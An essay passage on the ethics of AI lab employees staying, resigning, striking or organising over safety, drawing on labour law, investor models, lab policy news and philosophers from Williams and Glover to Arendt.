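Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that it aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin addressed people wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The Coalition offers help with organising, which is useful mainly to people who still have jobs at the labs, so it isn't a pledge to quit either.

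Such a group could strike. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that AI researchers have unusual bargaining power because a lab would struggle to replace even a dozen of the best. They wouldn't need an officially recognised union, since American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions. Some safety demands would qualify, such as better protection for whistleblowers or more staff for a safety team. Demands about AI that improves itself might also qualify, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs. If employees strike over a safety issue unrelated to their work, the company can legally fire them, though it might be reluctant to lose them.

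A strike avoids the main drawback of a joint exit because the researchers keep their jobs. They slow the lab by withholding their work, then return to it afterwards. In the invented example, 60 strikers would produce the slowdown without permanently giving up the 12 units of protection. But the slowdown ends when the strike does, unless the strikers win a lasting change.

Strikers at one lab would still face the objection that a competitor will overtake it. Astral Codex Ten proposes a deal between employees of different companies. Suppose OpenAI's executives order a new kind of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried to build one. If so, each group could refuse without giving the other company an advantage. Competition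 law is generally less strict about agreements between workers than between companies. According to the article, though, this example may be on the edge of legality, especially if it looked like a secret deal between the chief executives.

The deal would also be difficult in practice, because OpenAI's organisers would have to tell a competitor's employees what OpenAI was planning to build. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of breaking rules on sensitive information. The three said this was a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied having shared its intellectual property. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's accusations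 were probably false, but the company stands by them. The three warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak, and employees who are afraid to talk to a nonprofit are unlikely to negotiate with a competitor's employees.

Unions are also rare in this kind of work. The law professor Andrias says in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that only 1.3 percent of workers in America's professional and technical services belong to one. She suggests that tech workers often identify with their company's mission, but that this can also make them feel betrayed and ready to organise when the company abandons it.

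### What a model of investors suggests

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, models a similar problem among shareholders. In the model, companies can use a clean production method, which costs more, or a dirty one, which harms other people. Some investors care only about their own returns, and others also give some weight to the harm. Those who object can use exit, by selling their shares, or voice, by voting for the clean method.

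Exit works poorly in the model. When responsible investors sell their shares, the price falls a little, which attracts selfish investors who don't mind the harm. Their buying limits the pressure on the company. Voting works much better because shareholders choose what is best for society if most of them are even slightly responsible.

In an invented example, switching to the clean method costs a company 40 units and prevents 100 units of harm. The company has 1,000 equal shareholders, so each loses only 0.04 units, while everyone else together gains about 60 units on net. A shareholder who thinks her vote will decide the matter should therefore vote for the switch even if she cares about other people's interests only a thousandth as much as her own.

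The paper's conclusion is different when most investors are selfish. The responsible ones then lose every vote, so exit is more effective than voice, although neither usually achieves the best outcome. The paper also finds that an investor's reasons for joining an exit may not match society's interest in her joining.

The model fits lab employees only partly. They don't have votes, so a worried majority can't simply impose its choice on the executives. Their financial losses would also be more concentrated. A shareholder invested in hundreds of companies barely notices a loss at one of them, but a researcher may have most of her wealth in her employer's shares, and a slight concern for others might not persuade her to give up a large part of it.

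On the other hand, employees may have more influence by leaving than investors have by selling. Someone who buys a share takes on the same stake the seller had, but a lab that loses one of its best researchers may not find another who is as good. The result for a selfish majority also weakens the case for staying, since safety-minded people are probably a minority at most labs. If they can't persuade their colleagues or executives, they may put more pressure on the lab by leaving than by arguing, provided the lab can't easily replace them.

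### When a company makes the argument for staying

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but their company still builds models as powerful as OpenAI's. They justify this much as an employee might justify staying at a lab. They argue that someone will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders than only careless ones.

The strongest form of the argument holds even if Anthropic doesn't win the race. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works there, listed things a leading lab is unusually well placed to do. It can study the most advanced models and publish what it learns about making them safe, set standards that others copy, show the public alarming behaviour by its own systems, and support regulation with the authority of a company that would have to obey it. If Anthropic closed, the other labs would carry on, and there would be no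 such example to compare them with. Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also wary of relying on the company to do any of these things when the commercial cost would be crippling.

The main objection is that every lab can say this about the others. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, in an email later made public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic's founders then came to distrust OpenAI. If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, so a lab's confidence in its own caution is weak evidence that it is the most careful. Each new lab also gives the others another competitor to fear.

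A lab that really is more careful than its rival can still make things worse by entering the race. In an invented example, a careless lab working alone has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A careful lab with a 20 percent chance then enters the race, and each is equally likely to finish first, so the average risk falls to 25 percent. But if competition makes both labs hurry, adding 6 percentage points to each one's risk, the average is 31 percent. That is higher than the original 30, so the careful lab should have stayed out.

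Samin, a critic of Anthropic, rejects the premise that somebody will build such systems anyway. He asks what good it would do for Anthropic to build something that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. If the public understood the danger, he thinks, it wouldn't let any of the labs continue. Defenders of Anthropic can answer that they also want rules for everybody, but the company's record on this is mixed. Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. By his reading, the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by convincing a single federal court of an imminent risk, and the order would expire after 45 days. If he is right, the company was proposing a power that the government would find very hard to use. Amodei did later call for limits on the pace of self-improving AI.

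### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers pressed ahead could make the world less safe, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*.

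The change follows from the founding argument. If a careful lab does good by staying near the front, it shouldn't give up its place just because its own safeguards fall short, as long as its competitors' safeguards are worse. But this reasoning allows the company to continue when a pause would matter most, which is when several labs are close together and none knows how to make its models safe. In its original pledge, Anthropic told competitors and the public that it would stop at some point, whatever the consequences. Under the new policy, whether it stops depends on how it judges its rivals.

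A conditional promise can still be useful if it specifies what the other labs have to do. For example, Anthropic could promise to pause for three months if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same and outside evaluators confirm it. Its competitors would then know that if they agreed to pause, Anthropic would too. If Anthropic promised to stop only when it was comfortably ahead, they would have no such assurance and might conclude that they should catch up.

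After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still postponed training its next model without waiting for its competitors, but it chose the length of the delay itself. Altman has said that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, which sounds like the start of a conditional agreement. The Irish Times reported that the companies fear competition law forbids them to agree on a slowdown among themselves.

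### Military work that passed between companies

In 2018, protests by Google's employees led the company to give up Project Maven, which Andrias treats as proof that tech workers can change what their companies build. The protests changed Google's work but did not end Maven. By 2026 the programme was using a model made by Anthropic, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*.

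Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models in weapons that select and attack targets without human control, because it thought the models weren't yet reliable enough, the AI Safety Newsletter reports. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and later signed one with OpenAI. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a court temporarily halted the designation, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*.

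The newsletter describes OpenAI's contract as allowing autonomous weapons. Other reporting compared OpenAI's terms to Google's, which discourage such weapons but give the company no veto. These descriptions may be compatible, since a contract that only discourages a use still allows it. Either way, the Pentagon found a supplier that would accept weaker restrictions than Anthropic wanted.

Both cases support the claim that a customer can replace a company that withdraws. Withdrawing can still have an effect, because the next supplier may be slower, more expensive or less capable, and because a public refusal shows other people that the work is controversial. The Pentagon would have found it much harder to get round a refusal by all the leading labs. Google employees asked their company to refuse classified work, which would have been a step towards that, but Google signed.

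Anthropic's decision also seems inconsistent with its founding argument. By that reasoning, it might have accepted the Pentagon's terms and tried to make the weapons safer from within, since a less careful company would otherwise take the contract. It refused, perhaps because its leaders expected to have little influence over how the military used the models, or because they thought some uses were unacceptable no matter which company supplied the models. An employee who leaves a lab over its military work could give the same reasons.

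### Choosing as if for everyone who reasons alike

The labs face a harder problem than the 100 researchers, who all prefer to leave together if enough people will take part. Two labs may both prefer a joint pause to a race, yet each may gain by racing while the other pauses. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

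Some philosophers think that the dilemma changes when the two sides reason in the same way. If you play it against an exact copy of yourself, your copy will make the same choice you do, so either both of you cooperate or neither does, and you do better if you both cooperate. They conclude that a person should sometimes choose as if she were choosing for everyone whose decision is closely correlated with hers. On this view, an AI lab might have a reason to stop even without an agreement.

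Carlsmith takes this idea seriously but doesn't think it requires Anthropic to shut down unilaterally. Some developers' stated values and intentions suggest they would go ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their decisions aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so if Anthropic stopped, that wouldn't mean that they stopped too. But he thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

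Another Anthropic employee, who works on making models more capable, has applied the same test to his own job. He thinks the way the world is developing AI is reckless, and would prefer a global halt lasting decades to the present course. He said in 2025 that he would probably quit if he thought many people at other labs felt as he did. He stays because he doesn't think any sizeable group elsewhere makes decisions the way he does, and because he believes it is valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence.

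In the invented example, the researcher is right to stay if only 30 of the 100 researchers reason as he does, because their leaving would remove 6 units of protection without slowing the lab. If 60 do, they should all leave, but each may be staying because he wrongly believes he is in a small minority. A conditional pledge would let them find out how many others reason the same way. They would only have to sign it and keep their word, even if they don't share a theory of rational choice.

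Carlsmith's objection is also somewhat weaker if the developers who refuse to cooperate are well behind. Suppose the two leading labs would each pause if the other did, and the nearest company determined to race is nine months behind them. The two labs could pause together for several months without losing their lead, and use the time to test their models and improve their safeguards. But they would have to estimate the gap correctly and prevent the company behind them from stealing their work.

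## Whether keeping one's hands clean is a good reason to leave

An employee may refuse to help build an AI system she thinks is dangerous even if nobody joins her and the lab builds it anyway. Her refusal then prevents nothing, and it may do harm if a less careful colleague takes over the work. Two British philosophers, Bernard Williams and Jonathan Glover, debated in the 1970s whether such a refusal can still be right. Their main example was a scientist deciding whether to work on chemical weapons.

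### George the chemist

Williams introduced George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of his poor health. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to another young chemist who has no scruples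 and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist admits that he made the offer partly because this candidate alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Utilitarians would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the research would probably go more slowly. Williams thought they would find the answer obvious. George would be unhappy, but Williams argued that a strict utilitarian can't give his unhappiness much weight. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's distress, then he is distressed about doing the right thing, which is irrational by utilitarian standards.

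In a companion example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot 20 people, chosen at random, to discourage protest. Their captain offers a visitor named Jim the "privilege" of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other 19 go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all 20. Utilitarians would tell Jim to shoot.

### What Williams did and didn't claim

Williams objected that utilitarians hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he called negative responsibility. On this view, it makes no difference in itself whether George advances the research or his refusal lets a rival advance it. Williams thought this ignored the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". He focused on whose intentions lead to the harm rather than on the distinction between acting and failing to act, which he considered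 too unclear to settle hard cases. If Jim refuses, he gives Pedro an opportunity to kill 20 people, but he doesn't make Pedro shoot.

Williams connected this idea with integrity. Some of a person's projects are commitments on which he has built his life. If George must give up his opposition to these weapons whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results, then those plans determine what he does, and his own convictions hardly matter. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

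His conclusions were more limited than this language suggests. From this point of view, he wrote, "the utilitarian solution would be wrong" in George's case. He supposed the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, but thought nobody could discover this by asking only a utilitarian's questions. He didn't claim that integrity outweighs any amount of harm, and he pointed out that someone can reject consequentialism and still believe that any kind of act might be right if the alternative were terrible enough. He gave no rule for deciding which cases are like George's and which are like Jim's. This fits his general view that ethical life is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* puts it, too untidy for any systematic theory.

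Williams suggested that the two cases might differ because the people Jim could save are standing in front of him, while the victims of George's research are hypothetical. In this respect an AI researcher is more like George, since nobody knows whom an AI disaster would harm or whether one will happen. But if she believes that billions of lives are at risk, the possible harm is far greater than anything Jim faces.

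Williams also asked how far an objection to killing people is an objection to their deaths. A similar question is awkward for George, because if he mainly wants the world to have fewer chemical weapons, he might achieve more by taking the job and doing it slowly. Integrity gives him a reason to refuse only if he is also committed to not making such weapons himself. Łukomska (2022) supports this reading of Williams in the Polish article *Moralność wyalienowana* ("Alienated Morality"), where she argues that his main disagreement with utilitarians was about the relationship between a person and her actions.

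So George's example fits some lab employees better than others. A researcher who trains increasingly capable models while believing that nobody should build them is doing what she opposes. Someone who tests those models for dangers presumably wants somebody to do that testing. She may still worry about complicity, because her work helps the company, but George's reason for refusing doesn't directly apply to her.

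### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) is partly a reply to Williams. Glover thought that someone who keeps his hands clean while others suffer for it gives too much weight to his own purity. He compared this attitude to that of a wicked old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. She is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. The onion breaks, and she falls back into the lake.

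Williams replied in 1976 in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He considered only cases in which refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to something worse, and thought it evasive to pretend that such cases never happen. He thought self-indulgence depends on motive, so the bad results of a refusal don't show that it was self-indulgent. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent person thinks about her own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Similarly, a man might act recklessly because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan.

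Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagined a man who abandons someone who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare, mainly because he likes to think of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. Similarly, an employee may stay at an AI lab because she enjoys seeing herself as the one responsible person there, who accepts dirty hands so that others can keep theirs clean. She is then as self-indulgent as a colleague who resigns to admire her own purity, and she can use the replacement effect as a flattering justification for staying.

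Williams also denied that integrity is a motive. People with integrity act on what they care about most deeply, and they needn't think about their integrity to do so. George should be thinking about what the weapons do to people. Williams thought the words "not through me" don't express a motive either. Someone who says them might be afraid of contamination, might be too proud to let others make him do something, or might have a serious objection to the act. Other people can't judge the refusal until they know which motive is behind it.

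Williams acknowledged that it can be hard even for the person refusing to tell whether the refusal is self-indulgent. He thought that giving up a lot in order to refuse was some evidence against self-indulgence, though people also make sacrifices for the sake of their self-image. An employee who gives up unvested shares has therefore partly answered the charge. George's case is less clear, because his wife and children would bear much of the hardship caused by his refusal.

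### Looking clean, being clean and keeping a good name

An employee who only wants to look clean would be content to keep working at the lab in secret. Wanting a good reputation isn't shameful, and her reputation affects her friendships and career, but it is a private interest like her salary. It can't justify leaving if her staying prevents serious harm to others.

An employee who wants to keep her hands clean may object to what the work does, or she may enjoy thinking of herself as untainted, a distinction Williams draws. To tell which, she could imagine that the lab drops the project for commercial reasons the day before she plans to resign over it. She will be relieved if she cares about the work's effects, but if she is a little disappointed to lose her chance to refuse, her self-image is probably part of her motive.

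She may also want to protect her reputation because she will need it later, for example to persuade legislators or to lead an organisation that monitors labs. This reason is practical and need not be self-indulgent. In Glover's version, a scientist who turns down weapons work can campaign wholeheartedly against those who accept it. If he takes the job for subtle utilitarian reasons, he can still campaign, but most people will think him a hypocrite.

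To judge how strong this reason is, someone thinking of leaving has to predict who will listen to her, on what subject, and whether they would stop listening if she stayed another year. Staying can also improve a person's credibility, as it did for Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic. People who leave may fall into their own version of the effectiveness trap, protecting their good name for years without ever using it. Because she could easily mistake vanity for strategy, she might ask herself whether she would accept a bad reputation if it made her more useful.

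### When "someone else will do it" works as an excuse

Glover agreed with consequentialists that results decide what is right, but he was suspicious of the excuse that someone else would do the same. A contract killer or a police torturer could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take the job. He distinguished the claim that one person's part makes only a small difference from the claim that it makes none.

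The first claim often rests on what Glover called a size illusion. A donation that saves one person from a famine seems trivial only because the famine is so large. In other cases, many people each do a little harm to many victims. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Before the second raid, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch. He called this the principle of divisibility.

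The same reasoning applies to a researcher who says her work hardly affects the pace of AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year. Each is responsible for a little under nine hours. Nobody would notice nine hours, but by Glover's principle she can't treat them as zero.

The principle doesn't help if somebody else would do her share. When another bandit is waiting to take the place of one who drops out, the villagers lose the same number of beans. To answer the claim that one person's choice makes no difference, Glover therefore looked at its less obvious effects:

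- A scientist who declines weapons work is free to look for something useful to do. His rivals may not choose their work by how much good it does, so if he took the job, they would be less likely to use their own freedom well.
- Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins it. By refusing on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate in science. A rival who fails to get the job will probably just complain about the shortage of posts.
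- If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired, he has to deceive people constantly. Glover doubted that anyone could easily keep this habit out of the rest of his life.
- He may come to feel disgusted with himself even if he thinks his reasons are sound. Glover thought that people need self-respect in order to behave morally at all.

The third effect would be especially serious at an AI lab. A researcher who stays to secretly slow down a project gives her colleagues good reason to distrust her results, including any evidence that a model is dangerous.

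How much a refusal influences other people depends on who refuses. Glover thought that a refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have a large effect, but that most people's would have little. Williams agreed that George was too obscure to set a precedent. Other people are more likely to notice and copy a refusal by the head of safety at a leading lab. But she also has more power, so a bad successor would do more harm.

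Glover also described spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. A small party that gains votes looks more likely to win next time and so attracts more voters. One person's refusal could likewise help lead others to refuse, though he warned that people can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow.

Sometimes all these effects are too weak to justify refusing a job. Glover's example was a scientist whom few colleagues listen to, with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. If a replacement is certain, it is permissible for him to take the weapons job. Glover rejected several ways of avoiding this conclusion. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because an accurate description of "that" has to include that someone equally qualified would otherwise step in. A list of absolute prohibitions would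 be very long, and nobody has explained how to decide what belongs on it. He also rejected appeals to fairness when one person's failure to do her part doesn't make things harder for anyone else.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover, questions this last step, noting that people who care about fairness think unfairness is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. By this standard, a researcher who takes a large salary for work she wants everyone else to refuse treats herself as an exception, even if her own refusal would change nothing.

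Glover ended by suggesting that, where the excuse is sound, it may be better not to publicise it. The worry, as the Pomona notes explain, is that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. It is too late to keep the argument quiet at AI labs, where staff have heard it many times, often from colleagues who, like them, have money at stake in believing it.

### Can a good person be right to do the wrong thing?

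Glover thought that people defend refusals like George's because they confuse judging an act with judging a person. We can admire someone's honesty or horror of killing and still think it led them to the wrong decision. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine quality that had too strong a hold on him. But if Jim said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and was preserving his integrity by letting 19 more people die, Glover would tell him Dostoevsky's story of the onion, in which a woman being pulled out of hell kicks away the others clinging to her and falls back in.

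He also denied that people lose their integrity by overruling a moral feeling. Someone may be revolted by experiments on animals, then consider what medicine gains from such experiments and decide that her first reaction was exaggerated. She hasn't betrayed herself, because she weighed some of her moral feelings against others.

Williams answered that critics can't rely so heavily on the distinction between act and person. Suppose it is good that George has a deep aversion to making weapons, and that anybody with this aversion would refuse the job. Critics who call his refusal wrong can't mean that he should have thought more carefully, since he thought as such a person does. They also can't want people to be raised without the aversion. Williams argued that utilitarians who value such characters have to accept that people who have them will not always do what utilitarianism requires.

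Some later consequentialists accept this. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton argued that a consequentialist needn't calculate before every decision. She can have good reason to be a person with firm attachments, even though they will occasionally lead her to do something that isn't for the best. But she must be willing to change if she finds that living this way does more harm than good.

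Railton's reply gives even a consequentialist some reason to care about keeping her hands clean. A safety researcher who would never soften a test result is more useful than one who would do it for a good enough cause, because other people can rely on what she reports. She may one day lose a job because of this rule, even though bending it would have let her prevent more harm there. She can still be right to have the rule, as long as it covers something specific. If she is only vaguely determined never to be part of anything bad, that is less useful to her colleagues, because they can't predict what she will refuse.

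### A certain successor and a probable one

George and Jim are extreme examples because both men know what will happen if they refuse, which lab employees seldom do. In an invented case, a researcher believes that nobody should yet build an AI system that can design its own successors. Her lab asks her to lead the training of one and says that a particular colleague will do it if she resigns. He has announced that he will drop safety checks she would insist on. Those checks would prevent 6 units of harm. Her resignation would be worth 5 units, 3 from her next job and 2 from preserving her good name.

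If only results matter, she should take the job, since 6 is more than 5. Now suppose she doesn't know who would replace her, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance of someone like this colleague and a 30 percent chance of someone as careful as she is. Staying is then worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 units, which is less than 5, so she should leave. Staying is better only if the chance of a careless successor is above 83 percent, so leaving can be better even when a worse successor is likely.

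Her good name doesn't change the answer when the successor is certain, since leaving is worth less than 6 with or without it. When the successor is only probable, her good name decides the matter, because without the 2 units it adds, leaving would be worth 3 and she should stay. A good name is therefore a respectable reason to leave but a fragile one, since the case for resigning fails if those 2 units are wishful thinking.

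The integrity argument doesn't depend on uncertainty in this way. George's rival was certain to take the job, and Williams still thought the utilitarian answer was wrong. If the researcher would only make a reckless project slightly less reckless, she can reasonably refuse to lead it, even though someone worse will. If her checks would almost certainly prevent a catastrophe, her position is closer to Jim's, and on Williams's view she should probably take the job. Nobody has shown exactly where one kind of case becomes the other. Glover would call even the first refusal a mistake, since it leaves the world slightly worse off. A better estimate of what her successor would do wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

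An employee has a stronger case for refusing if she is unsure that her successor would be worse. Williams accepted that the more horrible an act is, the more probable its good result must be before anyone can justify it. A 70 percent chance of a worse successor might justify staying in a dull job at a company she distrusts, but it is a weak justification for building something she thinks could kill a great many people.

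Her wish to look clean, or to feel proud of being clean, shouldn't decide either case. If her successor is certain to be worse, leaving for the sake of her self-image harms other people, and if he is probably worse, it puts them at risk. She might still be right to leave in the second case, because her next job and her good name are worth more than her checks, and a vain motive wouldn't make the decision wrong.

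Keeping one's hands clean is therefore a good reason only for someone who would have to do the objectionable work herself and who objects because of what the work may do to people. Even for her, it isn't a good enough reason if refusing would very probably lead to disaster. When it is good enough, it is a reason to refuse that work, which may not require leaving the lab. Williams admitted that his examples, especially George's, arbitrarily limit what the person can do. George can only accept or decline the one job he is offered. The researcher can decline to lead the training run and ask to keep working on something she believes in, and she needs to resign only if the lab won't let her.

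## Which compromises influence can justify

Even a lab that lets an employee refuse one project will expect her to compromise on others. She might have to approve a release she thinks is premature, or defend the company in public despite her doubts about it. If she refuses every time, she will probably lose the influence she stayed for.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a director could prevent 7 units of harm by winning an argument over an important decision at the end of the year. Before then, her colleagues ask her to approve a release that she thinks is too risky. They will go ahead without her, but her approval would reassure customers and so add 2 units of harm. If she votes no, she will lose her place on the committee. Voting yes adds 2 units of harm but keeps her chance to prevent 7, so it seems worthwhile if that chance is above 29 percent.

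The calculation is less reassuring if the director faces five such votes before the end of the year. Each time, she weighs 2 units of harm against the 7 units her influence is worth and votes yes. By December her approvals have done 10 units of harm, which outweighs her influence. If she had foreseen all five votes, she should have refused at the first, when keeping her place meant 10 units of harm, or at the second, when it still meant 8. From the third vote on, at most 6 units of harm lay ahead, so voting yes was worth it.

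### Walzer on dirty hands

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) that a person can be right to do something and still do wrong by doing it. In one of his examples, a decent candidate can win an election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest local party boss. In another, a captured rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day. A newly elected leader orders the rebel's torture to save the people in the buildings, although he believes that torture is always wrong.

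Walzer thought the leader might have been right to order the torture and should still feel guilty. A strict utilitarian would find this confused, since in their view the best available act can't also be wrong. Walzer replied that overriding a moral rule doesn't cancel it, so the leader still broke a duty to the prisoner. We also have a practical reason to want leaders who feel this guilt, because someone who feels none about ordering torture will probably order it too easily.

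Walzer wanted the guilty person to be punished for the wrong as well as feel bad about it. He was drawn to the assassins in an Albert Camus play, who expect to die for a killing they think is justified. Politicians with dirty hands seldom face such a penalty, and neither do executives at AI labs.

If Walzer is right, the director who approves a risky release wrongs the people it endangers, even if her vote was the best one open to her. She owes them an explanation when she can give one, and she should find the second vote no easier than the first. But voters chose Walzer's leader to act on their behalf, while nobody outside the company chose her. He also expects to save particular buildings within hours, whereas she hopes to win an argument months later. The idea of dirty hands describes the moral burden a justified compromise leaves her with, but it doesn't show that her compromise is justified.

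### Degrees of complicity

Most lab employees never approve a release, but many contribute to one. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has done humanitarian work, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, explain how to judge the seriousness of such contributions. They consider how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how much the contributor adds, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's aim.

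The first three factors roughly multiply, so if a person had no idea what she was helping with, or if her help made no difference, her complicity is slight no matter how terrible the wrong was. Sharing the wrongdoer's aim increases her complicity even when her contribution is small.

Suppose a lab releases a model without adequate safeguards, exposing the public to a serious risk. The wrong is equally bad whoever contributes to it, but the other factors would differ among three employees who saw the danger.

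| | Researcher who makes models more capable | Employee who tests models | Director who approves releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for contributing | High, if she could find other work | High, but lower if managers hid how they would use her results | Highest, because she sees the evidence and can vote no |
| Size of the contribution | Large for a leading researcher, smaller if a colleague would have done the same work | Small if she only reports dangers, large if the lab can't release the model without her report | Large if her vote decides the matter, small if the others would outvote her |
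| Sharing the aim | Wants a more capable model, though perhaps not an early release | Usually wants the lab to wait | Wants the company to succeed and may accept the risk as the price |

The researcher might say that she has a different aim, such as protecting people from other companies' AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument in a September 2026 statement that Willison quoted. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against the dangers of other AI, but warned that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. A researcher who works on such defences shares less of the objectionable aim than one who only wants to win the race. But if the lab uses the same model for defence and for winning the race, she contributes just as much to its release.

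The tester seems the least complicit, but that depends on what the lab does with her report. She is mainly helping to prevent the wrong if executives delay the release when she finds a problem, but if they publish the report and release the model anyway, she has helped them look careful.

The vote that makes the director complicit also gives her the chance to stop the release, so a high degree of complicity doesn't automatically mean that someone should leave. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity counts against an act, but that the good the act achieves can outweigh it. Humanitarian workers faced such a choice after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when some of the killers controlled refugee camps in what was then Zaire and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew late that year, while other sections stayed longer because the refugees still needed doctors.

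### Arendt against the lesser evil

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Germany in 1933, was much less forgiving. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she considered Germans who kept their posts under the Nazis and later claimed they had stayed to prevent something worse. David Luban reconstructs and tests her argument in *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), a study of government lawyers in the Third Reich.

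Arendt's first claim was that in politics obedience is support, whatever a person privately thinks. She didn't expect officials to become martyrs, but she thought the regime would have collapsed if enough of them had quit when the Nazis took over the country's institutions.

Arendt also thought that staying damaged people's judgement. "Those who choose the lesser evil," she wrote, "forget very quickly that they chose evil." She argued that governments exploit this by introducing bad measures gradually, as the Nazis did with their measures against Jews. At each stage officials went along because they thought refusing might make things worse, until nothing worse could happen.

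Luban adds that officials who stay affect each other's judgment. In an alarming but unclear situation, people check whether those around them are alarmed. An official who sees her colleagues working as usual concludes that things can't be so bad, and they conclude the same from watching her. Lepora and Goodin call one form of this "complicity by consorting", though they count it as complicity only if it contributes to the wrong.

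Arendt knew that critics would accuse her of "germ-proof moralism", of being unwilling to get her hands dirty. She replied that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. This is an empirical claim, so historical evidence can count against it.

### Two lawyers who stayed

Bernhard Lösener was the Nazi interior ministry's legal specialist on Jewish matters. He had joined the party in 1930 and later said he had thought its antisemitism was just propaganda. In September 1935 his superiors sent him to Nuremberg to help draft the race laws that Hitler wanted to announce at a rally. By Lösener's account, the drafters gave Hitler four versions, and Hitler chose the mildest.

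Lösener focused on limiting the number of people the laws would harm. Party radicals wanted to count anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent as a Jew. He helped secure a rule that generally required three Jewish grandparents, and estimated that this protected up to 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent from persecution under the laws. He also claimed to have saved 20,000 lives by persuading Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt Jews in mixed marriages from deportation.

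He obtained these exemptions by working on the persecution of everyone else. He drafted the laws and the decrees that put them into effect, and co-wrote an official commentary. Later he drafted a letter recommending the sterilisation of people with two Jewish grandparents. He defended the recommendation as a way to save them from being killed, and said he had first made sure that the sterilisation would be technically impossible.

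In December 1941 Lösener learned that German Jews deported to Riga had been murdered, and he asked for a transfer. He kept working at his old job for another 15 months before starting the new one. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested him for sheltering a couple who were on the run after the attempt to assassinate Hitler.

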